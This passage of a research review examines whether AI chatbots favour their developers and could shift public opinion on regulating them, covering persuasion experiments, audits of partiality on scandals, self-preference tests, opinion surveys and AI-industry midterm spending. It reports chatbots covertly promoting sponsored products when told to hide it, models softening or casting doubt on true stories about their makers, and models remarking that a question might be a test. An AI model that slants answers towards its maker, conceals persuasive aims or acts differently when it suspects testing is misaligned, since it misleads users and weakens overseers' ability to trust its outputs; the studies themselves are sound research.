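Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so these books were no better than the others on average. They then promoted the sponsored books in different ways.

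| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

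The detection score is how often, on average, participants were right when they identified a book as promoted, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the instructions to promote certain books had a very large effect, which did not vary significantly between models from five developers.

Besides praising sponsored books, the chatbots sometimes added doubts and warnings about the alternatives or described them in a flat, cursory way. Conversations with these tactics more often ended with a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. Still, a chatbot could use the same tactics when discussing laws. It could steer Priya toward self-regulation without praising it, by attaching a caveat to every argument for liability.

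Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction because, however people had chosen their book, they were about as willing to keep it rather than take a dollar. That seems too strong. Most people in every group took the dollar, so few can have cared much about their book. The chatbots influenced what Lindblom calls preferences, and these were weak. A considered judgement about who should pay when an AI product causes harm may be harder to change.

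### Whether warnings protect people

The evidence is mixed on whether people discount what a source tells them when they know it is biased. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the writing assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. Fisher and colleagues found that the 54 percent of people who noticed a model's bias changed their views about as much as those who did not. However, the sample was small, and the people who noticed may have had the most obviously slanted conversations.

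In the book experiment, shoppers chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often when they saw "Sponsored" labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, and they ran the labelled and unlabelled versions two weeks apart with different recruits. The labels may have helped a little, but even with them, more than half of the shoppers chose a book that the chatbot was promoting.

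Two newer experiments are more encouraging. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection when they then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment run in Britain in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. One group saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, which is roughly what the EU requires. Another also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion.

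These results are compatible if warnings work best when people know what to resist. Someone who knows that a chatbot will argue against a tax can examine its arguments with that in mind. This is harder for someone accepting suggestions while writing an essay, because she has no opponent to argue with and a label that says only "AI" doesn't show which way the text leans.

Disclosure of this kind would be least useful where circularity is most likely. If a campaign instructs a chatbot to oppose a law, a regulator could require the campaign to disclose those instructions. But if the slant comes from post-training, there may be no instruction to disclose, and even the developer may not know about the slant.

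### From a measured shift to a shaping share

An invented case turns these results into a shaping share, *s*. Suppose that average support for an AI liability law is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that developers want no such law, so their position is 0. Suppose also that a chatbot arguing against the law moves people as far as the AI moved participants in the 2026 study. The model's first equation then gives

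s = (opinion before − opinion after) / (opinion before − developers' position)

Right after the conversation, support is 60 − 12.9 = 47.1, so *s* is 12.9 / 60, or about 0.22. Five to ten months later, the shift is 1.9 points, so *s* is about 0.03. The confidence interval for the later shift gives a range for *s* of roughly 0.01 to 0.06.

These values apply only to people who had the conversation. If one adult in ten had it, the shaping share for the whole public would be about 0.02 at first and 0.003 some months later. About a third of adults would need to have had such a conversation very recently for *s* to reach 0.07, the low estimate for the doctors' campaign.

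The calculation treats the starting figure of 60 as unshaped opinion, although other companies and politicians have already influenced it. If support began at 40, *s* would initially be 0.32. The calculation also assumes that people are as easy to move on AI liability as on the ten British questions. Like the model, it counts true information as shaping.

The most doubtful assumption is that a developer's chatbot would argue as hard as a model instructed to persuade. A consumer chatbot that openly campaigned against a liability law would quickly draw press coverage. A subtler slant would be harder to notice but probably weaker. In the book experiment, the chatbot lost more than half of its extra influence when it also had to hide what it was doing.

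### What laboratories leave out

Real users can return to the same chatbot for years, while most participants discussed an issue once. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation about the liability law every month, each one adds 12.9 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift remains a month later. The shift just before each new conversation would settle at about 8.6 points, which would make *s* about 0.14 instead of 0.03. That estimate is probably too high, because the fourth conversation is unlikely to add as much as the first. Nobody has run this experiment, so the effect of repetition could be anywhere from negligible to several times that of one conversation.

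Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers weak evidence that repetition matters. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They gradually took on some of its bias. However, judging faces is very different from forming views on tort law, and the experiment lasted only a single session.

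In ordinary life, people also hear from other people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared with a chatbot and then discussed the same subject with another person. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions most, even though they trusted it less. So an AI's influence can carry over into a conversation between people. But the study was small, and the chatbot's position was based on the participant's opinions, not a company's interests.

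Researchers also choose what people talk about in these experiments. Participants in Fisher's experiment could ask anything they liked about an assigned subject. Outside the laboratory, a user must first think to ask about AI liability, and few do. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. This suggests that the laboratory results overstate how far one chatbot can move public opinion in a short time.

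None of these experiments gave the same person two rival models that moved opinion in opposite directions. An experiment could let people consult both models before they decide, to test Hayek's view that rival producers offset one another. If the effects cancelled out, a market with several developers would protect the public, at least on questions where the developers disagree.

Competition between users would not remove a developer's influence either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer could still favor one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for. This could happen if, for example, a trade association and a victims' group both used the model to campaign on a liability law.

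### The experiment that circularity needs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot slanted in its developer's favour changes what people think about regulating that developer. Such an experiment is needed to test Lindblom's argument. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about social media, but the company behind their language model had no obvious stake in how people viewed that industry. Some of the 707 issues in the 2025 study may have concerned technology companies, but the main results combine all the issues.

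The nearest case is *DeliberationBench* (2026), a randomised experiment in which Americans discussed policy proposals with a chatbot. Six of its twelve topics concerned how AI chatbots interact with people, so some participants discussed rules for the kind of product they were using. The experiment tested whether these discussions changed opinions in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens learn about an issue and debate it together. It did not test a model slanted towards its maker's interests.

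Talking to a chatbot about anything teaches people something about chatbots, which could change their views on how to regulate them. An experiment on views about defence spending would not have this problem. The researchers therefore had the comparison group talk to a chatbot about travel. This is the right design for measuring the effect of the discussion, but it removes an effect that matters for circularity. Enjoying planning a holiday with a chatbot might make someone less inclined to regulate the company that supplied it, even if the conversation never touched on regulation.

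The result of a direct test is hard to predict. People might distrust what a chatbot says about its own maker. But they might also be easier to persuade than on most subjects, because they know little about AI law. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot shifts users' views on laws affecting its developer without needing the developer's permission. They could survey people about a pending liability bill, then assign them to use a commercial chatbot as sold, the same chatbot with hidden instructions to protect its maker, or a rival's chatbot. In a comparison group, some would talk to a chatbot about travel and others would not use one. The researchers would survey everyone again six months later. The version with hidden instructions would show how far a developer could shift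 opinion if it tried, but only the unaltered version could show whether the existing product has such an effect.

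## Audits: whether chatbots favour the companies that made them

The persuasion experiments measured slants that the researchers themselves had built in. To learn whether commercial chatbots already favour their makers, researchers have to audit them by asking many models the same questions and comparing the answers. Finke and Casper published the fullest such audit in 2026, on how models discuss their makers' scandals. They registered their hypotheses and method before collecting any answers, so they could not pick whichever comparison was most striking.

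### How the audit worked

The researchers gathered two years of coverage of AI companies, up to April 2026, from The New York Times and from Hacker News, a site where technology enthusiasts share and vote on links. One of Google's models rated how damaging or controversial each story was and grouped stories about the same event. Four specialists in AI policy and journalism suggested events that the search had missed. This produced 206 negative stories. They then chose three models from each of seven companies, including the oldest and newest suitable ones on a service that sells access to many developers' models.

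Each of the 25 prompt templates combined a story with a request a user might plausibly make. These included requests for a summary or a fact-check, and questions about whether to cancel a subscription, whether an employee should resign, or how the story reflected on the chief executive. Two questions were about regulation: whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more, and which policies might help.

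Judge models from the same seven companies scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how favourable the language was, how favourable a position the answer took, and how much damaging information it left out. An answer's favourability is the average of these three scores. The researchers did not tell the judges which model had written each answer.

### What counts as partiality

A model that describes its maker's scandals kindly may simply be a cheerful model, or its maker's scandals may be minor ones. Partiality is the kindness that remains after allowing for both. In simplified form, the estimate for a company is

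partiality = [(a − b) − (c − d)] / 4

*a* is the average score of the company's own models on stories about the company, and *b* is their average on stories about other companies. *c* and *d* are the same two averages for everyone else's models. Dividing by 4, the distance from the lowest score to the highest, turns the result into a fraction of the scale. The scores in this table are invented.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Partiality |
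|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's models are cheerful about everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The stories about the company are milder | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The company's models favour the company | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

Cheerfulness raises *a* and *b* together, and mild stories raise *a* and *c* together, so both effects cancel out. The real calculation uses regression to remove these effects, along with differences between judges and between templates. Using a Google model to choose the stories therefore probably did little harm. If it had picked mild stories about Google, all the models would have scored higher on them.

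A model could get the same estimate by being soft on its maker or hard on its maker's rivals. The estimate also doesn't show which answers are right. When xAI's models view an xAI story more favourably than the other 18 models do, the other 18 could be wrong. They seem unlikely to be wrong across dozens of stories, although they may have learned from much the same news coverage and so could make the same mistakes.

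### Four companies with an effect and three without

The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest estimates among each company's three models.

| Company | Partiality | 95 percent confidence interval | Range across its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.130 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.048 to 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.037 to 0.057 |
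| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.031 to 0.047 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | −0.003 to 0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.026 to 0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

Chance alone would rarely produce results like the first four. The researchers shuffled the unexplained variation in scores among comparable answers a million times, and the actual figures for xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic were at the extreme edge of the shuffled results. OpenAI's was almost as extreme. There is no clear evidence that chatbots from Alibaba, Meta or Google favour their makers.

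On the five-point scale, the effect is about 0.6 points for xAI, 0.3 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Anthropic and 0.14 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper believe that all four are large enough to matter in ordinary use. This is plausible for xAI. An effect as small as OpenAI's is less of a concern in a single answer, though it could add up over millions of answers if readers respond to it at all.

The answers the researchers print are more dramatic, but they are not typical, because the researchers deliberately selected the most unexpectedly favourable answer from each company's newest model. Given a story about Grok consulting Musk's posts, Grok 4.3 called the incident a "transient reasoning quirk" and wrote that the user had no reason to change anything. A DeepSeek model, asked whether an accusation from OpenAI justified more regulation of DeepSeek, wrote that regulation "should follow evidence, not competitive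 panic".

At each of the four companies where the study found an effect, the newest model was the least partial, but most of the differences were tiny. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and its much older GPT-4o 0.032, while Grok 4.3 tied with another xAI model to three decimal places. DeepSeek's newest model scored 0.048, clearly lower than the 0.133 of the one before it, but the company's oldest model in the study had scored 0.065. The registered plan did not include the comparison between models.

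### Weak points in the scoring and the stories

Language models graded the chatbots' answers. The researchers tested whether these graders also favoured their own companies and found no sign that they did. Human graders would still have been a useful check, because deciding whether an answer "leaves out" something damaging takes judgement.

Models sometimes doubted that a story was real, perhaps because it broke after their training ended. A keyword search for such doubts flagged 22 percent of the answers from Anthropic's models on stories about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of their answers on other companies. Adjusting for the date when each model's knowledge ends hardly changed the results, and left Anthropic at 0.045. Unequal doubt may therefore be one form of the favouritism. A model misinforms users when it tells them that a true story looks fabricated, even if it does so politely.

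At least 23 answers from two Claude models contained remarks that the question might be a test. A model may answer differently when it recognises a test, and newer models may be better at recognising tests, which would also explain why they seemed less partial. In these answers, however, recognising a test could have made the models seem more partial, because the remarks accompanied doubts about stories that were bad for Anthropic.

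The automated search found only 10 usable stories about DeepSeek and 2 about Alibaba, so the researchers added 5 about DeepSeek and 10 about Alibaba by hand. Alibaba's result is therefore weak evidence of how its models would discuss the company's next scandal.

### Forecasts, careers and grades

A story about misconduct makes a conflict of interest obvious. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism in questions where the company's name should not affect the answer. They changed only the company in a question and compared many answers.

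In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models gave much the same answer whichever company was named, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly higher probability when the investment was in Google. A model could reasonably read this question as being about the particular investment. A second test rules out that reading by asking whether *any* company will use language models to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, with the company's name appearing only as a tag at the end of a tweet. The results were similar.

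The test on careers is the most relevant to political questions. A user with an interesting job has an offer of better pay for duller work elsewhere, and asks only for research papers on how much an interesting job matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more encouraging about leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. If Priya asked for research on AI liability, she could receive a list biased in the same way.

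Finally, coding agents picked the best of four answers, all written by a single model but labelled with the names of different models. With no bias, each label would be chosen 25 percent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 26 percent. OpenAI's agent preferred the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the names, the bias disappeared. Hiding the company's name is an easy way to remove this bias from grading, but it would not help anyone who wants to ask about the company.

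Most models in the careers test gave users little warning, mentioning a possible conflict of interest in fewer than 1 percent of their answers. Claude Fable 5 did better, mentioning one in about 55 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but such a disclosure doesn't tell the user which papers are missing. In the scandal study, some Claude models also volunteered that Anthropic had made them, and no other company's models did the same. Disclosure and favouritism evidently occur together in these models, so a disclosure is no evidence that an answer is balanced.

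Betley and colleagues warn against using their results as a ranking, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. Such tests are likely to catch Claude's habits better than other models' habits.

### A preference that follows the name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" with one of two names. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude matched the good words with their own names and the bad words with a competitor's in 87 to 98 percent of cases.

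The researchers then tested GPT-4o through its programming interface, which software developers use, and the preference vanished. The model favoured its own name in 51 to 53 percent of cases, close to chance. The website apparently has a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. The programming interface supplied no such prompt, and without it GPT-4o readily accepted that it was Claude.

Adding one sentence to the prompt that identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT restored its preference for OpenAI, which it favoured over Google in 98 percent of cases. When the sentence falsely identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 10 percent. The researchers also invented a model called Kingo and a company called Ramp AI that had supposedly trained it. Models told they were Kingo strongly preferred Ramp AI.

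Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that word associations do not always predict decisions, so they also asked GPT-4o and Gemini to evaluate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. The evaluations tended to follow the assigned identity, but the differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced them. *Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends*, an informal test with a simulated purchasing assistant, is consistent with these results but is much weaker evidence.

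### Where the three studies agree and clash

All three studies cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Developer | Discussing scandals | Forecasts, careers and grading | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favours itself | Favours itself in all four tests | Strongly favours itself |
| OpenAI | Favours itself slightly | Mostly neutral | Strongly favours itself when the model has its identity |
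| Google | No clear effect | Neutral to slightly against itself | Strongly favours itself |

The evidence that a chatbot favours its maker is most consistent for Claude. It also covers Claude models newer than any in the scandal study, so the apparent improvement in Anthropic's newest model in that study did not mean the problem was about to disappear. The studies disagree only mildly about OpenAI. An effect of 0.036 is small enough for a different set of tests to miss, and questions about scandals may prompt defensive answers that forecasts do not.

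The findings on Google's models are harder to reconcile. The word-matching study used older versions of Gemini, and Google may have changed something since. Even those versions were inconsistent in practical decisions. When Gemini was given its correct identity, it preferred job candidates who praised Gemini, but it did not favour security software that ran on Gemini, and it rated a medical chatbot that ran on Claude as slightly safer than one that ran on Gemini.

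Another possibility is that some models in the scandal study did not connect themselves with their makers. Finke and Casper also used a programming interface, and their published prompts contain no line telling a model who made it. One of the Google models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had agreed that it was Claude when Lehr and colleagues asked. Meta's and Alibaba's models, which seemed impartial about scandals, also preferred their own names in the word tests once the prompt identified them. The chatbots on these companies' own websites, whose prompts usually identify them, could therefore be more partial than the audit suggests.

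This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had shown the same confusion and was still slightly partial about scandals. Repeating the audit with one extra sentence in each prompt would show how much identity matters. The result might not always be worse for the company. When Betley and colleagues separately tested whether moral preferences distort estimates, the system prompt from Claude's website often greatly reduced the bias.

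### Three explanations of partiality

Finke and Casper consider three explanations, which may all be partly true. A company may have intended its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the behaviour by accident, for example by training a model on writing by its employees, who probably describe the company favourably. Or the model may have developed the tendency itself, perhaps because protecting its maker would help it survive or gain influence.

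Their evidence that companies intend this favouritism is thin. They cite Anthropic's rule on harms from Claude's own conduct, but a model could misapply that rule without anyone intending it. Intent is more plausible at xAI, where someone once instructed Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk, but that does not explain the other companies' results.

Favouritism towards Ramp AI is hard to explain by deliberate training, since the company was invented and nobody had trained a model to like it. The result also suggests a simpler explanation than a model protecting its own survival. People usually write favourably about themselves and their own side, and a model that has learned from their writing may do the same for whichever company its prompt names as its maker. If so, a developer could cause the favouritism by accident, just by telling a chatbot who made it.

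But a tendency learned from human writing should appear to a similar degree in every company's models. In the scandal study, xAI's effect was four times OpenAI's and Google had none, so something in each company's training or data must matter as well. Outsiders cannot tell these causes apart by testing finished models, but a developer could do so by running the same audit after each stage of training, and could publish the stage at which the partiality appeared.

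Whether the bias is deliberate matters less for preference circularity, because a softened account of a scandal leaves readers equally uninformed either way.

### Shared outlooks and biases towards the whole industry

A model can also reflect its makers' outlook without favouring their company. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people in whichever of six languages each model supported. Each model then judged, in a fresh conversation, how favourable each of its descriptions was. Asking for descriptions resembles ordinary use more than a political questionnaire does.

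American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

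Buyl and colleagues did not measure what anyone at these companies believed or try to identify causes, so their title claims more than their data can show. They also refuse to call the models biased, because they doubt that a neutral position exists. Their results are good evidence that a user's choice of model affects the political outlook she meets, but not that the companies are serving their own interests, since Google gains nothing obvious from a favourable description of an environmentalist.

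An outlook shared across the industry could still protect it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on careers, study, investments and start-ups usually put AI first when they listed it. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10 percent. Some enthusiasm may be justified, but the models also overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI.

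The scandal study could not have detected a bias of this kind, because it compares each company's models with those of its competitors. If all 21 models were equally lenient towards the AI industry, every estimate would be zero. This makes the study hard to use as a test of Lindblom's argument, since he thought business did the most damage on questions where companies agree.

### What nobody has audited

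None of the seven companies appears to have replied publicly to Finke and Casper, and no independent team appears to have repeated their study. When companies discuss bias, they usually mean political bias. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Anthropic answered a critical audit of four chatbots by the company Forum AI in May 2026. Anthropic asked to see the data and said it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three developers did not comment.

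A chatbot's political balance is a poor guide to whether it favours its maker. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 96 percent on a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic built and released, while Meta's Llama 4 scored only 66 percent. In the scandal study, xAI's later models were the most partial, whereas a version of Llama 4 showed no clear partiality.

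Audits also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) returned to four models a year after a fairness audit in September 2025. Their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service that the auditors used. The fourth kept its name but behaved differently. A regulator relying on one clean result could certify a product that had already changed. Finke and Casper have published their code, so repeating their audit on each new model would be fairly easy.

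The largest gap concerns AI regulation. The scandal study's two templates on regulation come closest to filling it, but the researchers did not report their results separately, and an estimate from two of the 25 templates would be less precise. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a model in which researchers had planted scepticism of AI regulation when it discusses particular laws, to test methods of finding such behaviour. The paper's method instead found a related behaviour, in which the model urged rapid deployment and dismissed safety reviews. This suggests that auditors could find part of such a slant and still miss its effect on answers about legislation, but it does not show that any commercial chatbot has such a slant.

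Audits therefore help to establish the first link of the circle, that firms have the means to shape public views, because some developers' chatbots already give answers that favour their makers. Audits cannot establish motive, since the bias may be accidental, and they leave the other three links untested. Nobody has counted how many users ask about these companies, and none of the audits involved readers, so there is no evidence that the answers changed anyone's preferences or any law.

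Researchers could at least extend the audits from scandals to legislation. The partiality formula would work for laws that affect developers differently. For example, a rule on downloadable models would burden DeepSeek, which lets people download its models, more than Anthropic, which doesn't, so researchers could compare how the two companies' models describe it. But every developer might oppose a liability law, and comparing their models would not reveal a slant they all shared. Researchers would then need a standard from outside the industry, such as how the same models discuss liability for carmakers, or how lawyers with no stake in AI would answer Priya's question.

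## Surveys and elections: what the public wants done about AI companies

American surveys show little sign that support for regulating AI companies has weakened as chatbots have spread. Concern about AI is as high as it was in 2023, and most people want more regulation, including most of those who use AI every day. If the companies strongly influenced what people thought of them, support for regulation should have fallen.

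### Opinion since 2023

The Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows their answers, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), alongside the share of adults who use ChatGPT, from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

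| Year | More concerned | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

The latest figures on concern come from Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Pew reworded its ChatGPT question that year, so the latest increase in use is less certain than earlier ones. Still, ChatGPT's audience more than doubled while overall concern hardly changed. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so if using it made people friendlier to AI, the change should have appeared first among the young.

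Gallup's figures are slightly better for the companies. Opinion moved towards the firms for two years, and then most of that shift reversed. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent of Americans said AI does more harm than good. That share had fallen from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent before rising again. Only 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, which was lower than in 2025 but somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

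Several surveys asked more directly about regulation or the pace of AI development, including polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and Fox News (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Two more recent ones are the AP-NORC Center's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and a University of Southern California (USC) survey described in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026).

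| Survey, 2026 | Sample | Question, in substance | Main answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 5,119 adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly, 63% | Too slowly, 2% |
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 adult citizens | How much has government done to regulate AI? | Too little, 65% | Too much, 8% |
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | Which should regulation put first? | Protecting the public, 80% | Promoting innovation, 19% |
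| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too quickly, 64% | Too slowly, 8% |
| USC, October | 2,980 adults | How much is government doing to regulate AI? | Too little, 76% | not reported |

Fox asked people to choose between two good things without mentioning any drawback of protection. But majorities still favor safety rules when pollsters mention one. In a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 80 percent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI then developed more slowly. Swartz (2026) found in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

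These figures limit how large the shaping share, *s*, can be. Suppose that the firms wanted nobody to support more regulation (*f* = 0) and that everybody would support it without the firms' influence (*u* = 100). With observed support at 76, the model gives 76 = (1 − *s*) × 100, so *s* is 0.24. Any lower value of *u* makes *s* smaller. The firms' position therefore has at most about a quarter of the weight in public opinion on this question, and probably much less.

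However, the ceiling depends on what the firms want. If half of their weight went to supporting more regulation, *f* would be 50 and the ceiling would rise to 0.48. If they all wanted more regulation of some kind, there would be no ceiling. Survey answers about "more" regulation can rule out the possibility that firms have talked the public out of wanting rules, but not the possibility that the public learned from firms which rules to want.

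People can also want rules without trusting anyone to make them. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026. The share with little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly stayed at 59 percent, although Republicans became more confident in the companies and Democrats less. A person who wants regulation but expects the government to botch it may settle for a company's promises, even if no company has persuaded her of anything.

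### Why heavy users differ from other people

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin broke down the USC result by how often people used AI. The share who said the government was doing too little was 73 percent among daily users, 77 percent among weekly users, 78 percent among monthly users, 84 percent among less frequent users and 76 percent among people who never used it. Daily users were the least keen on regulation, but their share was only 3 points below that of people who never used AI.

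The progressive polling group Navigator Research found that frequent AI users differed from other people more in their feelings about AI than in their views on regulating it. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), frequent users were more hopeful than anxious, by 40 percent to 26, while people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, by 58 percent to 11. But 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66 percent of all respondents.

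Even a large gap in support for regulation between daily chatbot users and everyone else would not show that using chatbots changed anyone's mind, because people choose whether to use them. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 50 are enthusiastic about technology, and 60 percent of them want more regulation. The other 50 are wary, and 90 percent of them want it. If 40 of the enthusiasts and 10 of the wary people become daily users, and nobody changes their mind, support will be 66 percent among daily users and 84 percent among everyone else, a gap of 18 points.

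Selection could also hide a real effect. If people who started using AI for work were unusually worried about their jobs, and the chatbot then made them less supportive of regulation, users and non-users might end up with the same opinions. To help separate selection from the chatbot's effect, pollsters could interview the same people before and after they started using one. A better test would be to give free chatbot subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves' opinions a year later.

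Chatbots did not yet play a large direct role in the 2026 election either. In the AP-NORC survey, 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for.

### The industry's money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 through a more traditional method, political spending. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of the candidates. Two rival networks dominated the spending.

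Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and opposes separate rules in each state. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, reports that it raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. Its opponent, Public First, wants stricter oversight and has a similar pair of committees. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

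Meta set up a committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to resist state regulation. Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the committee planned to spend $65 million on candidates for state office. Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to President Trump's advisers, planned to spend at least $100 million on candidates who would put his AI policy into law. Both figures are planned spending, so they are not comparable with what the two networks actually spent.

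NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates held safe seats. The races described below are more informative. The descriptions also draw on Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

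| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House primary, New York's 12th district | Leading the Future, $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| House primary, North Carolina | Public First, over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future and an allied committee, $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
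| House, Montana and North Carolina | American Mission, over $500,000 for Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | Both lost |
| House, Florida's 25th district | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries | Moskowitz won |

Bores had written New York's AI regulation law, and his defeat in June was the industry's best-known success. But the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much on the race and still lost, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory also had drawbacks for the industry. Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees, and Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

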